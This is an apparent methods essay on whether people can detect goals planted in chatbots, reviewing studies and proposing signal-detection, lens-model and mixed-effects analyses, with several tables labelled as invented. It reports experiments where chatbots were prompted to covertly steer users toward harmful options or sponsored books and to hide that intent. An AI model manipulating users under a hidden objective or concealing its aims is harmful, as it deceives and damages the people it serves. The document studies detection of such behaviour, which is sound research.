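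Seeing the plans changed how all 22 participants viewed their conversations. Before seeing them, one had "no clue" that the chatbot, Day, had conversational goals. Another decided that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". A third thought the plans didn't matter, comparing Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works.

Half of the participants became more critical of moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. For example, one had thought Day had learned not to go deeper, but the horizontal version was designed to avoid depth. Still, 16 participants credited Day with adapting to them, and people kept saying it "wanted depth" or "decided to move on". Yun and colleagues call this "pragmatic anthropomorphism", treating a chatbot as a social partner while knowing it is artificial. People may also just find it convenient to talk this way.

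The interviews help identify the moments that strike people as purposeful, which an experimenter could then vary. They can't show whether people can detect a goal, because every participant talked to a version of Day that had goals. The 11 who sensed an agenda were right in a sense, but if half of the people who talked to a chatbot without session goals also sensed an agenda, the suspicion would not be evidence of a goal.

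Day's persona could have produced that suspicion by itself. The prompt for both strategies instructed Day to claim a body and feelings, to bring up new topics, and to say when it was bored. A version with this prompt but no session goals would have been a good control.

The comparison between strategies is also weak, because the strategy a participant got depended on the date. Day used the vertical strategy until 22 July, the horizontal one for the next month, and then the vertical one again. Of the 18 people who experienced both, 14 started with the vertical one, so any difference between the two may partly reflect growing familiarity with Day.

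The reactions to the disclosure don't show that people can recognise a goal either, since participants had just read a list of Day's goals. A study could test this by showing some participants a plan that Day had never used. If they reinterpreted their conversations as readily as participants shown the real plan, the reinterpretation would come from being told about a plan rather than from recognising its effects.

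### How often people notice a hidden aim

Randomised experiments with a control chatbot are a better test. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with one of three versions of GPT-4o. Some people made financial decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others made emotional ones, such as how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three harmful ones.

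The neutral version had instructions to act for the user's benefit. The second version had a hidden objective to steer the user toward a particular harmful option, and its prompt offered 100 points for succeeding. The third had the same objective plus a list of established psychological tactics.

People switched to harmful options more often when the chatbot had a hidden objective. For financial decisions, they did so in 61.4% of cases with the second version and 59.6% with the third, compared with 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% for the second version and 35.8% for the neutral one, but the conclusion is the same.) For emotional decisions, the rates were 42.3% with the second version, 41.5% with the third and 12.8% with the neutral one.

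Sabour and colleagues asked people for their impressions afterwards. They didn't ask about ulterior motives, but some people mentioned them anyway:

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned signs of ulterior motives, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of ulterior motives, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |
| Found it helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
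| Found it helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |

Suspicion differed significantly between the three versions for financial decisions, so people had some ability to tell the versions apart, but it did not differ significantly for emotional decisions. Since nobody asked about motives, these figures may understate how many people were suspicious.

Sabour and colleagues take the high helpfulness ratings as a sign that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. This doesn't follow, because a customer can find a salesman helpful and still know that he earns a commission. The ratings are also weak evidence about perceived goals, since an assistant that acts for the user's benefit is pursuing an outcome too.

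In the financial scenarios, the tactics seemed to make people more suspicious. They also moved people's ratings of the options somewhat further in the direction the chatbot was pushing, but didn't make people switch to a harmful option more often. The extra suspicion could therefore be a response to the tactics themselves or to the stronger push. Each group had only about 39 people, so the gap between 13.2% and 28.9% is about six people.

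Salvi and colleagues asked people directly whether they had noticed any bias or promotional steering. Only 22.3% of those who talked to a persuasive chatbot said yes. That fell to 14.6% when the chatbot was also instructed to hide its intent. Those who noticed usually knew what the chatbot was promoting. On average, 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, or 68.0% when the chatbot was hiding its intent.

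The instruction to hide also weakened the chatbot's pursuit of its aim. The share of people who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 40.7%, and the extra length of sponsored descriptions fell from 67 words to 29. So the detection rate may have been lower because there was less to notice, and not necessarily because the chatbot hid the same behaviour more skilfully.

In another condition, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some books, and labelled those books "Sponsored". They scored each person's accuracy as the share of the books the person named that were sponsored, or zero if the person reported no bias. Average accuracy was 35.1%, compared with 17.9% without the warning. Even 35.1% is surprisingly low for people who could read the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the labels but didn't connect them with the chatbot's arguments. Some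 people may also not call promotion "bias" when the seller discloses it.

How often people detect a chatbot's goal depends on how obvious the experimenter makes it. When Smith and colleagues tried out a manipulative chatbot on 12 people, it was often blatant enough that participants recognised its intent unaided, so the researchers made it subtler for the main study. A finding that "most people can't tell" therefore applies only to the chatbots and instructions tested.

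### Separating sensitivity from readiness

A detection rate also depends on how willing people are to say that a chatbot has a goal. Someone who suspects every chatbot will detect every planted goal but be wrong about every chatbot without one. Researchers can use signal detection theory to measure this response bias separately from sensitivity, which is the ability to tell chatbots with a planted goal from those without one.

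The theory assumes that each conversation leaves the rater with an impression of purposefulness of some strength, and that she says "it has a goal" whenever the impression is stronger than her cutoff. Impressions vary, but they are stronger on average when the chatbot really has the goal. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of chatbots with the goal that she says have it, and let *F* be the false-alarm rate, the share of chatbots without the goal that she says have it. Then

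$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(.50) is 0 and *z*(.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average impressions of the two groups of chatbots, and it is 0 when the rater can't tell them apart. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the two averages. The rater is reluctant to attribute the goal if *c* is positive and does so readily if it is negative.

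In this invented example, half of the chatbots have a planted goal, and people judge them in a plain or a warm style. The last row shows a different result that the warm style might have produced:

| Style | Hits | False alarms | All "has a goal" answers | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | .60 | .20 | 40% | 1.10 | 0.29 |
| Warm | .85 | .50 | 67.5% | 1.04 | −0.52 |
| Warm, alternative | .70 | .65 | 67.5% | 0.14 | −0.45 |

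Warmth mainly made people readier to attribute a goal. The hit rate rose from .60 to .85, but false alarms rose as well, and sensitivity hardly changed. An experimenter who looked only at hits would wrongly conclude that warmth had made people much better at detecting goals.

In the alternative result, the warm style produces the same share of "has a goal" answers as in the main example, but people can barely tell which chatbots have been given a goal. This would be a more serious problem for users, because a stricter cutoff would reduce hits along with false alarms. In the main example, someone who knew about the effect of warmth could correct for it by requiring stronger evidence before judging that a warm chatbot has a goal.

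A change in the criterion doesn't show whether people lowered their standards or warmth made every chatbot seem more purposeful. If warmth strengthened all impressions by 0.81 standard deviations and the cutoff stayed the same, the criterion would fall from 0.29 to −0.52, as it does in the table. Either explanation would mean that style inflates perceived goals.

The estimates also need a lot of data. With 100 independent answers for each hit rate and false-alarm rate, the change in criterion would be clear, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.08 to −0.54. The interval for the change in sensitivity would run from about −0.60 to 0.48, so warmth might still have halved sensitivity. To claim that sensitivity stayed the same, the experimenter would need an equivalence test, as she does for behaviour.

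We can roughly estimate sensitivity and the criterion from Salvi and colleagues' data. Their accuracy scores imply that about 10% of people reported bias when the chatbot only put sponsored books first. If we treat that as the false-alarm rate and 22.3% as the hit rate, sensitivity is about 0.5 and the criterion is about 1.0. When the chatbot hid its intent, sensitivity is about 0.3 and the criterion is about 1.2.

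By this estimate, people were poor at detecting persuasion and reluctant to report it. Removing the reluctance wouldn't help much. A person with a sensitivity of 0.5 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The real sensitivity may be higher, because some people whose answers were counted as false alarms may have correctly noticed that the chatbot put certain books first.

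In their main study, Smith and colleagues had 488 people seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative messages and explained the incentives behind them. These participants' beliefs shifted 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than the other participants' did, and they rated the chatbot as less ethical, less reliable and less well-intentioned.

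Every chatbot in the study had a hidden objective, so the lower ratings could come from better detection or from greater suspicion of chatbots in general. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that badly calibrated warnings could make people too sceptical. They could test for this by adding the same interface to a chatbot with no hidden objective and having the interface flag ordinary compliments. If people rated that chatbot's intentions just as harshly, the warnings would have made them more suspicious without making them better at detecting a hidden objective.

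## How should human ratings and behavioural measures be combined in one experiment?

An experiment that varies training stage, persona style and planted goal together can show whether one of them changes the effect of another, which three experiments that each vary one factor can't. For example, people might notice a planted goal in a base model but miss the same goal after preference tuning.

The spreadsheet task may be too hard for a small base model, so suppose instead that chatbots help people plan a holiday. The planted goal is to find out how much the user can spend. For each model family, the experimenter varies three things:

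- The training stage is a base model, a model tuned on demonstrations, or a preference-tuned model.
- The prompt asks for either a plain or a warm style.
- The prompt either contains the planted goal or has an equally long instruction about something irrelevant, such as giving distances in kilometres.

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of each family. All twelve should get the same example dialogues in the same text format. The base model needs the examples to hold a conversation, and giving them only to the base model would mix their effect with the effect of tuning. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) follows a similar rule when comparing base and tuned models as judges of text, and treats comparisons between different prompt formats as confounded.

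The experiment needs the versions without the planted goal because a chatbot may ask about money just to give better advice. Everitt and colleagues cite several studies in which language models failed to ask clarifying questions, so these versions may rarely ask. Newer models may ask more often, so the experimenter should check that the planted goal still makes a difference.

### Keeping the raters' transcripts apart from the test

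Raters read the opening of a conversation, stopping before the user makes the chatbot's goal harder to reach. One group rates how much the chatbot is trying to find out what the user can spend. Another group answers a forecasting question: "The user hasn't said how much they can spend, and now changes the subject. How likely is the chatbot to ask about it within its next three replies?" Using separate groups keeps the forecasting question from influencing the ratings. Raters don't know which training stage a conversation comes from, and nobody sees the same conversation in both styles.

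The experimenter then runs each version through many new conversations in which a scripted user changes the subject, and counts how often the chatbot asks about money. She also uses an equivalence test to check whether the warm and plain versions behave alike.

The raters must not see the conversations that the experimenter scores. Suppose twenty chatbots are identical, and each asks about money in half of its conversations. If the raters read one full conversation per chatbot and the experimenter scored those same conversations, the ratings and scores would agree almost perfectly even though the chatbots don't differ, because the raters would only be reporting what they had just read.

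The ratings and the test must also concern the same goal. If people rated a chatbot's interest in the user's budget and the experimenter tested its search for a hotel, a low correlation could mean that people judged badly, or that persistence at one goal only weakly predicts persistence at another.

These invented results, averaged over the two styles, show what the full design could reveal:

| Training stage | Forecast without the goal | Forecast with the goal | Observed without the goal | Observed with the goal |
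|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base with examples | 30% | 45% | 10% | 35% |
| Demonstration-tuned | 40% | 60% | 15% | 45% |
| Preference-tuned | 70% | 74% | 15% | 45% |

Preference tuning raised people's forecasts of persistence without changing the behaviour. It also reduced the difference between forecasts with and without the goal from 20 percentage points to 4, although the goal affected behaviour as much as before. People therefore expected too much persistence from every preference-tuned version and were worse at telling which versions had the goal. Researchers could test whether people had become worse at telling them apart by collecting yes-or-no answers and analysing hits and false alarms.

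### Brunswik's lens model

The averages in this table don't explain why people became worse at detecting the goal. Perhaps the openings no longer contained useful cues, or perhaps they did and people relied on the wrong ones. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates these explanations. It describes how a person uses imperfect cues to infer a truth they can't observe directly. One side of the lens is how the cues relate to the truth, and the other is how they relate to the person's judgments.

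*Brunswik's Lens Model* (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, 2025) describes an early application of the model by Kenneth Hammond in 1955. Ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to inkblots. Hammond compared the estimates with the patients' scores on an IQ test, and the median correlation was .47. He also calculated how strongly each feature was related to the test scores and to each psychologist's estimates.

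In the chatbot experiment, the truth is how often a version asks about money after the user changes the subject. The judgments are people's forecasts, and the cues are features of the opening, such as enthusiastic phrases or specific questions about the trip. The experimenter fits one linear regression that predicts persistence from the cues and another that predicts the forecasts from the same cues. The lens model equation, which Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, trace to work by Tucker in 1964, is

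$$r_a = R_e\,R_s\,G + C\sqrt{(1-R_e^2)(1-R_s^2)}$$

Its terms are all correlations:

- $r_a$, called achievement, is the correlation between forecasts and actual persistence.
- $R_e$ is the correlation between actual persistence and the persistence predicted from the cues. It measures how informative the cues are when someone weights them as well as possible.
- $R_s$ is the correlation between the forecasts and the forecasts predicted from the cues. It measures how consistently people use the cues.
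- $G$, called matching, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is 1 if people's relative weights for the cues match those that predict persistence.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

If $C$ is 0, the second part of the equation disappears and achievement is the product of the other three terms. Here is an invented example:

| | Before preference tuning | After preference tuning |
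|---|---|---|
| Cue informativeness, $R_e$ | .70 | .30 |
| Consistency, $R_s$ | .80 | .80 |
| Matching, $G$ | .90 | .40 |
| Achievement, $r_a$ | .50 | .10 |

Achievement would have been about .22 if only $R_e$ had fallen (.30 × .80 × .90), and about the same if only $G$ had fallen, but the remedies would differ. When the cues are still informative but people weight them badly, showing people how the cues relate to behaviour might help. In the studies that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, information about the task was the most effective kind of feedback. But when $R_e$ is .30 and $C$ is 0, even perfect use of the cues can't raise achievement above .30.

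A fall in $G$ doesn't necessarily mean that people changed how they judge. Suppose there are just two cues, uncorrelated with each other, and these are their correlations with persistence and with the forecasts:

| Cue | With persistence before | With persistence after | With forecasts, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic phrases | .45 | .00 | .73 |
| Specific questions | .53 | .30 | .32 |

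These numbers produce all the values in the previous table, to two decimal places. Before tuning, for instance, achievement is .45 × .73 + .53 × .32, or .50. People gave each cue the same weight before and after tuning. Matching fell because they kept relying on enthusiasm after it had stopped predicting anything. The experimenter should therefore report the correlations for each cue along with $G$.

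### What the equation can miss

A cue that the experimenter didn't code may be linked to both the ratings and the behaviour. Perhaps people notice that some chatbots ask questions in a logical order, and those chatbots really are more persistent. With the values after tuning, a $C$ of .30 would add about .17 to achievement and bring it to .27. An experimenter who looked only at $R_e$ would underestimate how much information the openings still contained. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average $C$ of .13 when people had to find the cues themselves, as people reading transcripts do, compared with .03 when researchers supplied them.

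Coding more cues, however, can inflate $R_e$ by chance. If an experimenter fitted ten useless cues to 21 systems, the regression would on average explain about half of the variation, which corresponds to an $R_e$ of about .70. She can avoid this by fitting the weights on some model families and testing them on others. In Laubrock's study of whether messages were written by people or AI, 34 properties of the text gave an $R_e$ of .56, but only .40 on messages that weren't used to fit the weights.

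The twelve versions in the main design are also unsuitable for a lens analysis, because the experimenter assigned the warm style. She gave it equally often to versions with and without the planted goal, so warmth is a poor guide to which versions have the goal. If she then found that warm phrases didn't predict persistence, her own design would have produced that result. Brunswik addressed this kind of problem with representative design, in which researchers sample cues as they naturally occur.

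She should therefore add six versions of each family, one for each combination of stage and goal, with no instruction about style. She would use the original twelve to measure how style affects forecasts, and the new six to find out which cues each stage of training produces and whether those cues predict behaviour. With seven families and ten tasks, each with its own planted goal, there would be 7 × 10 × 2 = 140 cases without a style instruction at each stage.

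Removing one cue and seeing whether forecasts change can mislead us about which cues people use. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes language models that simulated survey respondents and, when one of a respondent's attributes was hidden, used a related one instead. People might also switch cues. For example, if "I want" were removed from a transcript, they could base the same forecast on exclamation marks.

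*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which applies this kind of analysis to the AI responses people reward, reviews evidence that people have real but partial insight into their own judgments, so their reports of which cues they used aren't fully reliable. If the reasons they give don't match the cue weights a researcher estimates, they may lack insight, judge inconsistently, or have something in mind that the researcher's cues don't capture.

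### How well people and models use cues

Karelaia and Hogarth combined 78 papers covering 259 judgment tasks, from laboratory exercises to professional work. Average achievement was .55, with $G$ at .81, $R_e$ at .79 and $R_s$ at .80. People were about as good at weighting cues when the outcome was hard to predict as when it was easy. So if $G$ and $R_e$ both fall after tuning, noise alone is a less likely explanation. But $G$ averaged .71 in tasks with more than three cues, compared with .88 in simpler ones, and a transcript has many cues.

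The base model's results are a better standard for the tuned model than the average of .55, which shouldn't be used as a standard for every rater. Another review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, reported .42 over 43 tasks and only .22 for studies in psychology. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, argue that previous reviews hadn't properly corrected for flaws in the studies they combined.

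*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) compared features of online self-descriptions with readers' judgments of whether a person or an AI had written them. Readers took first-person pronouns and personal experiences as signs of a human author, but an AI can easily produce both. One AI-generated profile in the study begins "I am a mother of three". People who read "I really want to help" as evidence of persistence may be making the same kind of mistake.

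Laubrock used language models instead of people as judges, and applied the lens model equation before and after tuning them. He asked them whether short German chat messages came from students or from AI systems. Most of the tuned models weighted the cues in the wrong direction, with $G$ between −.49 and −.61. They took long words and a formal style as signs of AI, but these AI messages imitated informal group chats. OLMo 2 was an exception, with a $G$ of .37 after training on demonstrations.

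The effect of tuning also depended on the model. When the task was to identify fake hotel reviews, $G$ fell from .83 to .26 in Gemma 3 4B but rose from .17 to .53 in Qwen3 8B. Testing either model alone would have missed this difference. These results don't concern goals or human raters, but they show that a lens analysis can compare stages of training.

Mao and colleagues come closer on the human side. They separately checked how much of the original text each translation kept. People's ratings reflected this only for the simple stories, even though the original was always on the screen next to the translation. An informative cue can therefore be visible without affecting people's judgments.

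### Are people rating goals or just warmth?

If the persistent chatbots also happened to be warm and competent, a general good impression of them could produce a high correlation between forecasts and persistence. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this in 1959, the multitrait–multimethod matrix. The experimenter measures several traits, each by several methods, and examines the correlations among all the measures.

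Here the traits could be goal-directedness, warmth and competence. People rate all three from the transcripts. Separate trials measure each one from behaviour:

- For goal-directedness, the test is how often the chatbot asks about money after a change of subject.
- For warmth, it is how often the chatbot responds to a worry the user mentions, such as a fear of flying.
- For competence, it is how often the chatbot's itinerary fits the dates and places the user gave.

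These are invented correlations between the ratings and the behavioural measures:

| | Goal-directed behaviour | Warm behaviour | Competent behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated goal-directedness | .20 | .50 | .35 |
| Rated warmth | .05 | .60 | .10 |
| Rated competence | .25 | .30 | .55 |

Two measures of the same trait should agree, so the values on the diagonal from top left to bottom right should be high. Each should also be higher than the other values in its row and column. Warmth and competence pass this test. Goal-directedness fails because people's ratings of it are more closely related to how warmly and competently the chatbot behaves than to whether it pursues the goal.

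The full matrix also includes correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Suppose rated goal-directedness correlates .65 with rated warmth, while the behavioural measures of the two traits correlate only .05. The ratings would then correlate for some reason other than the chatbots' behaviour, such as a tendency to give likeable systems high marks for everything. An experimenter who had only the ratings might conclude that warm chatbots are more goal-directed.

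The check depends on the choice of behavioural measures. If the test of warmth counted friendly phrases, its agreement with rated warmth would show only that raters had noticed those phrases.

### Many conversations are not many models

Running 1,000 conversations with a base model and 1,000 with its preference-tuned version can give a precise estimate of the difference between those two models. But this is only one comparison, which isn't enough to show what preference tuning usually does, because another developer's tuning might have the opposite effect.

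The number of model families matters more than the number of conversations. Suppose the effect of tuning on persistence varies between families with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a researcher tests two families with 1,000 conversations per version, the standard error of the average effect is about 11 points. With seven families and 50 conversations per version, it is about 7 points, even though the total drops from 4,000 conversations to 700.

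For this reason, Laubrock bases his overall conclusions on differences between model families. The Instruct and Think lines of Olmo 3 start from the same base model, so they don't count as two independent families.

A mixed-effects model is a regression that estimates average effects along with how much they vary between families, raters and tasks. A simple one for the forecasts would be

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 T + \beta_2 B + \beta_3 (T \times B) + a_f + b_f T + c_i + d_t + \varepsilon$$

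Here *y* is a forecast, *T* is 0 before preference tuning and 1 after it, and *B* is how often the version persists. The terms $a_f$ and $b_f$ give each family its own starting level and tuning effect, $c_i$ and $d_t$ allow for differences between raters and tasks, and ε is the remaining error. If $\beta_1$ is positive, tuning raises the forecast for a version whose measured persistence is 0. If $\beta_3$ is negative, forecasts follow behaviour less closely after tuning. A fuller model would also let $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ vary between families.

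A common alternative is to calculate an accuracy score for each rater and then compare the average scores. Murayama, Sakaki and colleagues note that researchers who study how well people judge their own memory often do this. In the chatbot experiment, a result from 500 raters who all read transcripts from the same two models might not apply to a third model, however strong the evidence appeared. Calculating $G$ separately for each rater is also risky, because a regression on the few transcripts one person saw will partly fit noise.

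With only two or three model families, the data contain almost no information about how much the effect of tuning varies between them, and a mixed-effects model doesn't make up for that.

### When correlations fall for other reasons

Measurement error lowers a correlation even when people judge well. If ratings have reliability $\rho_s$ and the behavioural score has reliability $\rho_e$, where 1 means no random error, the expected correlation is

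$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_s\,\rho_e}$$

Suppose the versions persist in 50% of conversations on average, with a standard deviation across versions of 20 percentage points. Ten conversations with each version would give the behavioural measure a reliability of about .66. If the ratings have a reliability of .80 and the true correlation between ratings and behaviour is .60, the experimenter will observe a correlation of about .44. With 200 conversations per version, the behavioural reliability would be .97 and the observed correlation about .53.

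She could also divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. This corrects the estimate on average, but the result can be far off if the reliabilities are low or poorly estimated. *Reducing Attenuation Bias in Regression Analyses Involving Rating Scale Data* (Glas, Jorgensen and ten Hove, 2024) proposes a model that estimates the error from raters and questionnaire items as part of the analysis, so that this error weakens the regression results less. Keeping forecasts as percentages also helps. *Teachers' judgment accuracy*, a meta-analysis, cites an estimate that one study lowered its correlation by at least 20% by reducing a continuous measure to two categories.

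A narrow range of systems has a similar effect. Imagine that preference tuning makes all versions behave more alike, so that the standard deviation of their persistence falls from 20 points to 5. People's forecasts still rise just as much for each extra point of persistence, with the same amount of scatter. If *r* is the original correlation and *u* is the new standard deviation divided by the old one, the new correlation is

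$$r' = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With *r* at .60 and *u* at .25, the correlation falls to .18. Neither the meaning of the cues nor people's use of them has changed, even though the drop looks like severe decoupling. Measurement error also matters more, since ten conversations per version would now give a reliability of only .09.

Planting goals of different strengths at every stage would help keep the range of persistence wide. The experimenter should also compare slopes (how many points the forecasts rise for each extra point of persistence), because a narrow range doesn't lower a slope the way it lowers a correlation. She still has to measure persistence accurately, since random error in the behavioural score would flatten the slope.

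Pooling the stages can hide what happens within them. In this invented example, each stage has three systems:

| Stage | Enthusiastic phrases per reply | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 1, 2, 3 | 30%, 20%, 10% |
| After preference tuning | 4, 5, 6 | 60%, 50%, 40% |

Across all six systems, enthusiasm and persistence correlate at .54. But within each stage, the more enthusiastic a system is, the less persistent it is. The overall correlation is positive only because the tuned systems score higher on both measures.

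Something similar happened in Laubrock's hotel-review task. After tuning, the average correlation between different models' judgments fell from .75 to .48 when he combined positive and negative reviews, but rose from .36 to .52 when he analysed them separately. The base models had agreed mainly because they all tended to judge positive reviews genuine, and most of the tuned models no longer did.

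### Which results would refute cue decoupling?

To test for decoupling, the experimenter needs a measure of whether the agency cues people rely on still indicate persistence. $R_e$ isn't enough, because it doesn't distinguish cues that predict more persistence from cues that predict less. If enthusiastic chatbots became the ones most likely to give up, enthusiasm would still predict persistence, only negatively, and $R_e$ could stay high while people who took enthusiasm as a sign of persistence were misled.

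Instead, she can use the weights people gave to agency cues before preference tuning to calculate a cue score for each transcript, before and after tuning. The correlation between this score and persistence shows how well people's ratings would track persistence if they applied those weights with perfect consistency. In the worked example, where people's weights never changed, this correlation equals $G \times R_e$ and falls from .63 before tuning to .12 after.

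The four main hypotheses make different predictions about what preference tuning does:

| Hypothesis | Forecasts compared with behaviour | Cue score as a predictor of persistence | Ranking of versions by forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate tracking | Change by about as much as behaviour does | As good as before | As accurate as before |
| General over-attribution | Too high by a similar amount for every version | As good as before | As accurate as before |
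| Cue decoupling | Could be too high, too low or correct on average | Worse than before | Less accurate, unless people switch to better cues |
| Suppressed cues | Too low, because the cues become rarer while persistence holds steady or rises | Could be as good as before | Could be as accurate as before |

More than one of these could be true. In the invented results for the holiday chatbots, forecasts for the preference-tuned versions were too high and also distinguished less well between versions with and without the goal. This would fit over-attribution together with decoupling, but people might also have started to weight the cues differently, so the experimenter would have to check the cue score.

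If the cue score predicted persistence about as well after preference tuning as before, that would refute decoupling for the models and tasks tested. The experimenter would need to show this with an equivalence test that accounts for measurement error and differences in range. People's forecasts might still have risen far above the chatbots' actual persistence, but that would be over-attribution rather than decoupling.

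The test works only if the cue score predicts persistence before preference tuning, because otherwise there is no correlation for the tuning to weaken.
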